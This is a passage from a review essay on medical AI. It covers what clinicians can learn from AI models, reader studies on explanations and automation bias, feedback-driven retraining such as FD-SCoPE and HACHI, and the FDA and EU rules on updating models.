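They then altered the X-rays. Removing the information about bone density made little difference, and neither did using images from a single hospital or type of machine. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was almost as good as the whole. The AUROC fell when they covered the areas that saliency maps highlighted, but it stayed at 0.67 or above, so the maps had not located all of the signal. The networks also did well on images filtered until no anatomy was visible.

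The filtered images suggest that the networks may be using texture too fine for a radiologist to see, so the obstacle may be human eyesight as well as a lack of ideas about what to look for. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any specific image feature that explained the results, though they allow that a combination of the factors they tested may account for part of them.

The danger is that a diagnostic model could pick up a patient's race from an X-ray and use it without anyone noticing. Doctors don't need to be taught to read race themselves, but if they can't see the signal, they can't check whether the model is using it.

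Later findings are more mixed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less well and did not carry over reliably to another institution. The networks seemed to predict race indirectly, through known differences between the groups of patients. Gichoya and colleagues had tested and largely rejected this kind of explanation for X-rays, so how networks predict race may depend on the type of image. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can also learn race or ethnicity from patients' vital signs alone.

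### Finding an Alzheimer's marker inside a model

Newer methods examine a model's internal numbers more closely than a saliency map can. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) applies them to Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model built by Prima Mente. Pleiades analyzes the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente used it to detect Alzheimer's disease among 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis.

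Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, first found that the model's internal numbers contained both the length of each DNA fragment and its methylation, the chemical tags attached to the DNA. It then broke the numbers down into separate features and estimated how much each one affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation and not to fragment length.

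They then built a much simpler model from 11 measurements of fragment length and tested it on 25 people from a different study:

| Measurements in the simple model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The model that combined all three was no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it had not just learned a general sign of brain disease. But 25 people is a very small sample, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length could reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. Larger studies are under way.

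This work covers the first three steps of the route, though the test at the third step was early and small. No clinician has learned anything from it yet. The fourth step would be different here because a doctor can't see the length of DNA fragments, so a laboratory would have to measure them. The doctor could still read the 11 weighted measurements and question a result, but she wouldn't know why shorter fragments would be associated with Alzheimer's, much as MYCIN's users didn't know the reason behind its rule on tetracycline.

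Other groups are looking for markers in the same way. *FINGERS-7B* (2026) describes a model that found patterns in gut bacteria which predict cognitive decline three to five years before symptoms appear, with an AUROC of 0.89.

### When what people learn goes back to the model

In Cha's experiment at KAIST, a Korean university, doctors labelled X-rays more accurately after studying correctly labelled examples, which improved the models retrained on their labels. The X-rays they studied came from the model's training data. Cha argues that the model's performance should not have improved if doctors could only pass back what it already had.

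The experiment had two tasks, each with different doctors. In one, telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones, the models trained by doctors who had seen the answers ended up performing about half a standard deviation better than those trained by the control group. In the other, harder task, telling fluid in the lungs from pneumonia, the gap was a full standard deviation. When Cha replaced the doctors with small neural networks trained on the same material, the networks learned, but the models trained on their labels did not clearly improve.

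Cha concludes that people can learn more from a few examples than a model can. That may be true, but the doctors also had years of medical training, which the simulated labellers lacked. A few labelled X-rays could have reminded them of things they already knew, or shown them the collection's threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal. The models were also far weaker than those in clinical use, having started with 90 X-rays shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. There were only 20 test images, so a single image changed a model's score by five percentage points.

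## Experiments on showing clinicians explanations and outcomes

The students who learned about sun-damaged skin had a short lesson before they were tested, but doctors who use an AI system at work usually get none. They see its output, sometimes with an explanation, while deciding about a patient. Researchers imitate this in reader studies, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases under different conditions.

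### Heat maps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. They estimated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

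Clinicians judged two cases unaided. For six more they saw AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map, a kind of saliency map, for each prediction. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, so an attentive clinician had a chance of catching the fault.

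Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it changed, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by only 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have had no effect, or they may have prevented more than half of the accuracy loss the model caused, but they clearly didn't prevent all of it. One likely reason is that these heat maps, like other saliency maps, can highlight the ribs without showing that the model relied on bone density.

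### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

An explanation that names the feature should be easier to check. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, trained a program on 3,611 images that dermatologists had annotated with the features they look for, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines. The program diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features. It also listed the features and outlined where it had found them.

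In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 66.2% unaided and 72.3% when they saw the program's diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, a gain small enough to be chance, but also raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the program by 18%. A hospital that judged the explanations only by its doctors' opinions would have overestimated how much they improved accuracy. When the program was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 68% with them, though that difference could also be chance.

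A newer study by much of the same group did find a gain in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each. The dermatologists' accuracy was 79.9% with the program's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations. This version of the program was more accurate than the earlier one, showed only the explanation it was most confident about, and didn't interrupt the dermatologists to ask for ratings of trust and confidence. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

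The gain is less than half an image per dermatologist. The dermatologists saw the explanations when viewing the same images a second time, so some of the gain could come from looking twice. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but a group that viewed the images twice without explanations would have shown whether it did.

A study of brain scans is consistent with the 2024 result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. Most of the improvement came from the prediction.

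### Marked regions that a doctor can check

Explanations may help more when they come from an interpretable model and point to something a doctor can verify at a glance. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early diabetic retinopathy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a disease in which diabetes damages the retina. The network works much like MedicalPatchNet, averaging the scores of small overlapping patches, so the highest-scoring patches are the ones that contributed most to the output. The program placed up to 12 boxes around them. In annotated test images, 96% of the boxes contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had marked, such as a tiny bulge in a blood vessel.

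Six ophthalmologists judged 60 photographs in each of three conditions. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on 75% of them.

| | Unaided | AI output and confidence | Output, confidence and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
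| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The boxes saved time. They may also have helped with mild disease, where the lesions are few and easy to miss, but the difference between 61.7% and 73.3% could be due to chance. Three of the six readers also co-wrote the paper. Djoumessi and colleagues found no sign that wrong outputs reduced the ophthalmologists' accuracy, but each reader saw only 15 wrong outputs per condition, and the study was too small to rule out some harm.

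A test of whether explanations help clinicians must include wrong AI outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in that study was correct, so an explanation that only persuaded people to agree would have raised their scores as much as one that helped them think.

### Automation bias

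Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. It partly explains why a faulty model can make doctors perform worse than they do unaided, as happened in Jabbour's study and when Tschandl's group altered their network's output.

People may follow bad advice whether it comes from an AI or a human, though. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no clear difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses.

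| | Wrong on both cases with bad advice | Right on both |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 28% | 28% |
| Internal and emergency medicine physicians | 42% | 17% |

Some of these physicians would have been wrong without any advice, but we don't know how many because the study had no unaided group. Still, the researchers randomly assigned good and bad advice to cases, and both radiologists and other physicians did much better on cases with good advice.

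The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. A doctor who has agreed with a program several hundred times in a row may not be checking closely when it makes a mistake.

### Does anyone learn from the advice?

Clinicians generally perform better with an AI's help. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) combined ten studies and found that AI help raised clinicians' sensitivity from 74.8% to 81.1% and their specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Clinicians who weren't skin specialists gained most. These figures measure clinicians' performance while they were using the AI, so we can't tell from them whether the clinicians learned from it or just copied its answers.

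Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, separated the two by testing people again without help. Members of the public looked at pictures of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, for instance that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up three times:

1. Participants answered a question unaided, to show what they already knew.
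2. They answered a second question with one of several kinds of help.
3. They answered a third question unaided, to show what they had learned.

The table gives the average gain as a share of the possible improvement, so going from 60% to 70% correct would count as 0.25. The ranges cover three experiments.

| Help with the second question | Gain with the help | Gain afterwards, unaided |
|---|---|---|
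| AI's answer and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Own answer first, then the AI's answer and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| AI's explanation without an answer | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| No AI; told "correct" or "not quite" afterwards | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| No AI; told the same, with an explanation | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.32 to 0.35 |

People who saw the AI's answer did better at the time but learned no more than people who had no AI and were told only whether they were right. Making them commit to an answer first didn't help them learn either. People did learn when they saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer from it. Gajos and Mamykina found this again when they repeated the experiment with new participants. AHRQ describes a similar "generation effect", in which people remember information better if they produce it themselves than if they read it.

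The last two rows are relevant to outcome feedback because participants had only two meals to choose from, so they could infer the right one from "not quite". They still learned much more when they also heard why. A single outcome without an explanation is probably not enough to show someone which feature of a case mattered. The doctors in Cha's study did learn from X-rays with only the true labels attached, but they had several examples to compare and medical training.

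It is unclear how far the meal results apply to doctors. The stakes were low, the simulated AI was always right, and the session typically took about six minutes, so the unaided question came almost immediately. Doctors may think harder about advice on a patient. The explanations also gave people general facts they could reuse, which a saliency map doesn't. A medical version could tell a dermatologist that the surrounding skin is sun-damaged, leave the diagnosis to her, and test her on new lesions a month later. The reader studies by Jabbour, Chanda and Djoumessi compared unaided and assisted decisions, or different kinds of assistance. This is a good way to measure a tool, but it can't show whether clinicians learned from it.

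People can also learn an AI's mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warning participants that the AI could make errors made them less likely to adopt its bias.

### Outcome feedback and synergy

A doctor can learn when to rely on the program without learning anything new about a disease. This could produce synergy, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. A 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies from many fields found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

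Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and didn't tell participants the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback. They also cite a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decisions, 6 of which gave such feedback.

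They re-analysed the 74 studies to see whether feedback made a difference. The figures below are in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals, and a positive number means synergy. The statistical model estimates each difference directly, so subtracting one column from another doesn't give exactly the same figure.

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
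| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

Berger and colleagues estimate an 84% probability overall that feedback is associated with higher human-AI synergy, and a 97% probability where the AI explained its output. They found no clear effect where it didn't. The firmest result in the table is that people who get explanations without feedback perform worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

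The evidence for feedback is promising but limited. None of the studies compared people who got feedback with similar people who didn't, so something else about those ten studies could explain the difference. Only four of them combined feedback with explanations, and the tasks included predicting reoffending and classifying beer reviews. In three datasets that recorded every decision, Berger and colleagues also found that participants moved towards a better-performing AI over time if they had useful signals to guide them. This is valuable, but the participants were learning about the AI, and they might have been no better at the task without its help.

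### Where clinicians and AI lose accuracy together

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what synergy requires. Suppose a clinician gives an answer, sees the AI's answer, and then decides, and that she never abandons an answer on which they agree. Only their disagreements can then change the result. Synergy occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

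- When she keeps her own answer against the AI's, she is right more often than wrong.
- When she switches to the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than wrong.

The first condition makes the pair more accurate than the AI, and the second makes it more accurate than the clinician. Campagner and colleagues counted these decisions in seven clinical studies, five of which used a simulated AI:

| Task | Kept own answer: right / wrong | Switched: right / wrong | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together |
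|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 | 77% | 73% | 80% |
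| Spinal X-rays | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 | 79% | 78% | 88% |

Synergy appeared in the last three studies, where clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the first condition was not met. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI leads people to rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

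The counts don't support that explanation very well. In those four studies, clinicians kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched only 16% to 41% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. They lost far more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They may have resisted the advice partly because they had to answer before seeing it, whereas Gaube's physicians saw the advice together with the X-ray. Asking doctors to answer first could protect them from automation bias but also make them too reluctant to change their answers.

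### How often an instructive error comes along

A clinician could learn when to defer to the AI in a disagreement if she later found out which of them was right. Suppose she reads 20 cases a day, and 5% of them are of a type on which the AI errs 40% of the time. She sees one such case a day, so the AI makes an error she could learn from about once every 2.5 days.

If she learns the outcome of every case, she could notice the weakness fairly quickly. Over ten working days she sees ten cases of this type, and there is an 83% chance that the AI gets at least three of them wrong. If its error rate on them were only 5%, that chance would be about 1%. She would still have to recognize what the errors had in common. If she learns the outcomes of a random tenth of her cases, collecting the same evidence takes 100 working days, or about five months. If she never learns the outcomes, she could use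 the AI for years and learn nothing from its errors. A typical experiment of 30 cases would include only one or two of this type, too few for her to learn much even with full feedback.

Disagreements are probably the best cases to follow up. In their 2025 eye-tracking study, Chanda and colleagues found that dermatologists' eyes came to rest on the screen about 20 times when they disagreed with the program's diagnosis and 14 times when they agreed, which suggests they were already thinking harder about the lesions they disagreed on. But as with retraining, following up only disagreements would miss the mistakes that the clinician and the program share, which the clinician may remember as cases they both got right.

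## Medical AI systems revised with clinicians' corrections

Developers can use the same disagreements to improve the AI if they find out whether the clinician or the AI was right and add the verified cases to the training data. To know whether this worked, they would have to compare the system's accuracy before and after retraining. There is little published evidence of this kind.

### Fifteen studies from 3,466 records

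A systematic review, *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026), looked for experiments in which human experts modified a medical AI system after its launch. It started with 3,466 records from 2020 to mid-2025 and ended with 15 studies. In ten of these, clinicians could review or overrule the output, but the model stayed the same. The other five retrained or refined the model:

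| System | Experts' input |
|---|---|
| CLARUS, a tool for exploring patients' protein networks | Changes to the links in a network, followed by retraining |
| Pneumonia detection | Examiners' feedback after seeing which features had influenced the output |
| Detection of abnormal heart rhythms | Physicians' corrections of errors, helped by explanations |
| Prediction of COVID-19 outcomes | Clinicians' checks on the model and its explanations |
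| Personalized nutrition | Experts' oversight of a language model's dietary advice |

At least two of the five were not working systems that learned from their users. CLARUS was a prototype that its developers tried on artificial data and a kidney-cancer dataset, and the clinicians in the COVID-19 project gave their input while the model was still in development. The review explains how experts' input reached each of the five models, but not whether anyone had verified the corrections or how much accuracy changed. According to the review, retraining can improve accuracy, but the field lacks rigorous, prospective evaluations in real clinics.

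Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) report in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* that AI with human oversight is more accurate and safer than either AI or clinicians alone. However, their narrative review did not extract results in a standard way or pool them. Their claim is also about how well people and AI perform together, so it doesn't show whether the AI improves over time.

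As an alternative to retraining, the systematic review proposes keeping the model's parameters fixed and letting clinicians adjust its inputs, its outputs or settings such as the alarm threshold. This would be quick, but a clinician who lowers the threshold after one missed cancer changes the sensitivity and specificity for every later patient, and the model may then perform differently from the version its developer tested. The review recommends limiting these adjustments and logging each one. It does not test the idea.

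### Turning corrections into programs

Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, did measure accuracy before and after feedback, although they simulated the experts. Their system, FD-SCoPE, answers questions about a table of 159 records from trials of cancer immunotherapy. Some questions ask for facts that the table doesn't contain. For example, it may list the drug nivolumab without recording that the drug blocks a protein called PD-1. FD-SCoPE handles such a question in three steps:

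1. It turns the question into a database query that selects the relevant trials.
2. A language model states a rule for working out the missing fact.
3. A short program applies the rule to each trial. If no program passes a check, the language model works out the values row by row.

An expert can inspect the query, the trials and the rule, and give feedback in two ways. If she approves an answer, the question and its query join a bank of examples, and FD-SCoPE retrieves similar examples to guide later queries. If she corrects some values, the language model writes a program to reproduce them. When there are at least six different values, FD-SCoPE withholds 30% of them while the model writes the program. It accepts only programs that match at least 90% of the values the model saw and at least 90% of the withheld ones. The model gets up to four attempts. For look-up rules that can't be tested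 on unseen values, the program must instead match 95% of all values.

With few corrections, the 90% requirement allows no disagreement. Out of ten corrected values, the model would be given seven, and the other three would test the program. One disagreement in either group would bring agreement below 90%, so if the expert had made one mistake, FD-SCoPE would reject a program that was right about all ten. The withheld group could include one mistake without causing rejection only if it contained at least ten values, which would take more than 30 corrections in total.

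To test the method, Roy Choudhury and colleagues split 1,500 questions of 31 types into 299 for feedback and 1,201 for testing. The feedback produced 24 programs and 72 approved queries. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of correct values that the system returns.

| Result on the 1,201 test questions | Before feedback | After feedback |
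|---|---|---|
| F1 | 77.9% | 84.9% |
| Questions with every value correct | 67.1% | 75.8% |
| Individual values correct | 84.6% | 92.6% |
| Individual values correct, for trials that supplied no corrections | 84.1% | 90.5% |

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which only half of the trials supplied corrections. Accuracy also rose on the other half, so FD-SCoPE had learned rules it could apply to new trials rather than just storing the answers.

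Ten types of question improved by more than one percentage point, while 20 hardly changed. On dosing schedules, F1 rose from 21% to 93%. But on 17 questions about drugs that block the growth of tumours' blood vessels, F1 fell from 100% to 6% because FD-SCoPE reused a rule it had learned for a similar type of question. The acceptance test could not catch this because it checked each program only against corrections for the type of question the program was written for. Davis's TEIRESIAS had a similar weakness, because it checked a new rule only on the case that had prompted it. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve every learned rule. This is at least feasible when the rule is a short program that the expert can read, whereas reading a retrained network's parameters is not.

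No clinician used the system in this study. The researchers replaced experts' corrections with reference answers they had generated with fixed functions, so the corrections were perfectly consistent and a program that could reproduce them had to exist. Clinicians would make mistakes and sometimes disagree. The task is also easier to verify than a diagnosis, because anyone can look up which protein a drug blocks. The experiment shows that a system can store good corrections and apply them to new questions, but it did not measure how many good corrections busy clinicians would supply.

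### Clinicians' criticism of an AI agent's models

Clinicians did help develop HACHI, the method behind the five-question rule for brain injury in children. Feng and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, San Francisco, designed it to alternate between an AI agent and a team of clinicians and data scientists. The agent searches patients' notes for phrases associated with the outcome and turns them into yes-or-no questions. A language model answers each question for every patient, and the agent keeps the questions that make the prediction most accurate. The team then criticizes the result and changes the agent's instructions, the data or the way the agent selects questions before the next round.

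For brain injury, the team started with the records of 400 children who had the diagnosis and 400 who did not, and ran four rounds:

| Round | Problem found in the previous round | Change | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 0.92 |
| 2 | One question was about a "brain bleed", which doctors usually know about only after a scan. Another depended on how staff wrote their notes. | Removed children who already had a diagnosis or scan result; reworded the questions | 0.90 |
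| 3 | A normal score on a coma scale raised the predicted risk. | Allowed only questions that moved the risk in the direction a language model expected | 0.90 |
| 4 | AUROC was 0.93 at one hospital and 0.71 at the other. | Gave the two hospitals equal weight | 0.91 |

The most important correction made the first model look worse: its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 when the team removed the children with known results. An agent working alone to raise the AUROC would have had no reason to drop the question about brain bleeds, even though the rule was meant to help doctors decide whether to order a scan. The fourth round raised the AUROC at the weaker hospital from 0.71 to 0.86 without lowering it at the other.

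The change in round 3 is more debatable. It would have blocked the dangerous rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients, but it would also block a true finding that contradicted current medical opinion. A method meant to discover new predictors should at least show the team what it has rejected for contradicting that opinion.

On the cleaned data, the AUROC rose only from 0.88 to 0.91 over the four rounds. Feng and colleagues did not run the agent for four rounds without clinicians, so we can't tell how much of this gain came from their criticism. The team could also see results on the test patients between rounds, and may have made changes that suited those patients. The final rule had a specificity of 81% at a sensitivity of 91%, much better than the 56% at 94% for PECARN, a widely used rule for deciding which children need a scan. But the researchers applied PECARN using only what staff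 had written in the notes, whereas doctors normally apply it while examining the child.

A second project predicted kidney injury after general surgery, which the researchers identified from blood tests. After the first round, the team noticed that the agent had considered only the patient and had ignored the type of operation. The table shows the AUROC after each round, including on patients from a later period:

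| Round | Change | Original period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Added surgical risks and the clinician's suggestions | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Defined the questions more precisely; considered medication | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The improvement in round 2 held up in the later patients, so it is the study's best evidence that clinicians' criticism helped. The changes in round 3 made no clear difference in those patients, though precise questions may still help different doctors give the same answers. Even the final model performed only modestly. At a threshold that caught 92% of the patients who developed kidney injury, it also flagged 69% of those who didn't.

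Each round took the team about one to two hours. According to *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), which describes building HACHI, clinicians' feedback went well beyond what the developers had expected. But users could change only the agent's general instructions, not edit the definition of a question directly. Each project also had just one clinician, and another might have noticed different problems.

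HACHI suggests that clinicians can contribute much more than corrected labels. They noticed that information had leaked into the data, that a cause was missing and that a model worked badly at one hospital. But all of this happened during development, on past records, so the project has not yet shown that a model in daily use improves because its users correct it.

### When a model follows the clinician too readily

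When clinicians share their reasoning with a language model, they also change its next answer without retraining it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this effect with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each version listed possible diagnoses from the case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's reasoning. The study used expert reasoning that included the correct diagnosis and misleading reasoning that left it out.

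| Clinician's reasoning | Average change in how often the AI listed the correct diagnosis | Range across the 21 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | +20.4 points | +9.2 to +44.2 |
| Misleading | −5.4 points | +0.2 to −29.8 |

The gain partly reflects copying, because a model could repeat the correct diagnosis from the expert's list without reasoning any better. Models also copied dangerous advice from the misleading version, which recommended tests and treatments that clinicians had rated by their potential for harm. On average, the models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal recommendations in at least one of 20 runs. Keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced this to 5%, while retaining 73% of the expert's helpful ones.

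Lopez and colleagues also had the simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis every time the clinician argued for it, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length before answering gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but accepted a valid correction only 26% to 28% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at accepting valid corrections while rejecting wrong ones.

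This also matters for retraining if a hospital saves the final answer from each conversation as a label. If the model has copied a clinician's mistake, the records will contain two matching opinions, although only one is independent. The hospital should therefore save the answer the model gave before it saw the clinician's reasoning, and still establish the correct answer separately. Lopez and colleagues recommend asking an easily swayed model for its own diagnoses first. They also found that, in three models, adding a statement of the clinician's uncertainty restored the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. A clinician who is confidently wrong is unlikely to add such a statement, but a hospital could build one into the system.

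### What radiologists want to correct

Feedback from daily practice depends on clinicians taking the time to give it. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about programs that read chest X-rays. The radiologists had all used such programs for four years.

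The clinicians wanted to mark an output as right or wrong, show where the error was and, if they wished, add a short comment. They particularly wanted to report recurring false alarms, such as nipple shadows, heart monitor leads and harmless features of bone. One radiologist said, "If the AI keeps misreading the same obvious things, it feels unreliable." The AI experts wanted more detail, including the type of error and its likely cause, because developers can do little with only "right" or "wrong".

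These wishes conflict because detail takes time. The radiologists averaged about 31 chest X-rays a day, so ten extra seconds on each would add about five minutes a day. But one AI expert warned that even one extra click is too many when a doctor repeats the task a hundred times. A reasonable compromise might be one click for familiar false alarms and a longer form for unusual errors.

Clinicians would also report some errors through a feedback button much more readily than others. A radiologist can see at once that the program has mistakenly flagged a nipple, and her opinion is probably enough to correct the label. But she can't report a tumour that both she and the program missed, so developers who retrained the program mainly on reported false alarms could make it less sensitive to real disease.

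Interviews are a good way to learn which errors bother radiologists and what kind of reporting they think they would use. They can't establish how common those errors are, whether radiologists would keep reporting them, or whether retraining would fix them. Participants also had different programs in mind, since the researchers did not show them a common example. All the radiologists used AI every day, so the study included none who had given up on it.

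### Rules on updating a model

A company that has collected good corrections may still need a regulator's permission to use them. In the United States, the main way to avoid a new application for every update is the predetermined change control plan. The FDA published its final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarizes an earlier version of the guidance, under which a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects.

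Once the FDA has authorized a device with such a plan, the company can make the changes the plan covers without submitting a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still need a new application. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain a skin-cancer model on new biopsied lesions, provided that its sensitivity on a fixed test set did not fall, but extending the model to a different disease would probably fall outside the plan. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and, unlike a regulation, is not legally enforceable.

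A plan makes it easier for a company to learn from users, but a company that has one may not be doing so. IMVARIA, for instance, updated its lung-scarring program Fibresolve under such a plan without relying on clinicians' corrections.

The American rules for language models are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after launch. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has also made AI one of its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. In systems like FD-SCoPE, each approved example or program can change later answers even though the language model's parameters stay fixed. Regulators who checked only whether the model had changed would miss such updates.

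Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) addresses feedback loops by requiring developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the systems' future inputs. This duty does not yet apply to AI in most regulated medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027 for those devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. The duty may leave a gap, because a model that stays locked between yearly updates arguably does not "continue to learn", but its developer could still retrain it on outcomes that the previous version had influenced.

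## Trials and field studies of clinicians working with AI

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, revised an AI system called AI Consult in response to its clinicians' complaints, without retraining the model. It then looked for signs that the clinicians were learning from the system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the system. Its users are clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after three years of training and a one-year internship.

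### Green, yellow and red alerts

Whenever an officer finishes part of a patient's record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescriptions, AI Consult sends the record to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o without the patient's name. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the officer can choose whether to open the message.
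- Red means a possible danger to the patient. The officer has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can leave her decision unchanged.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of a patient diagnosed with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis didn't mention the anaemia, and the clinician added it.

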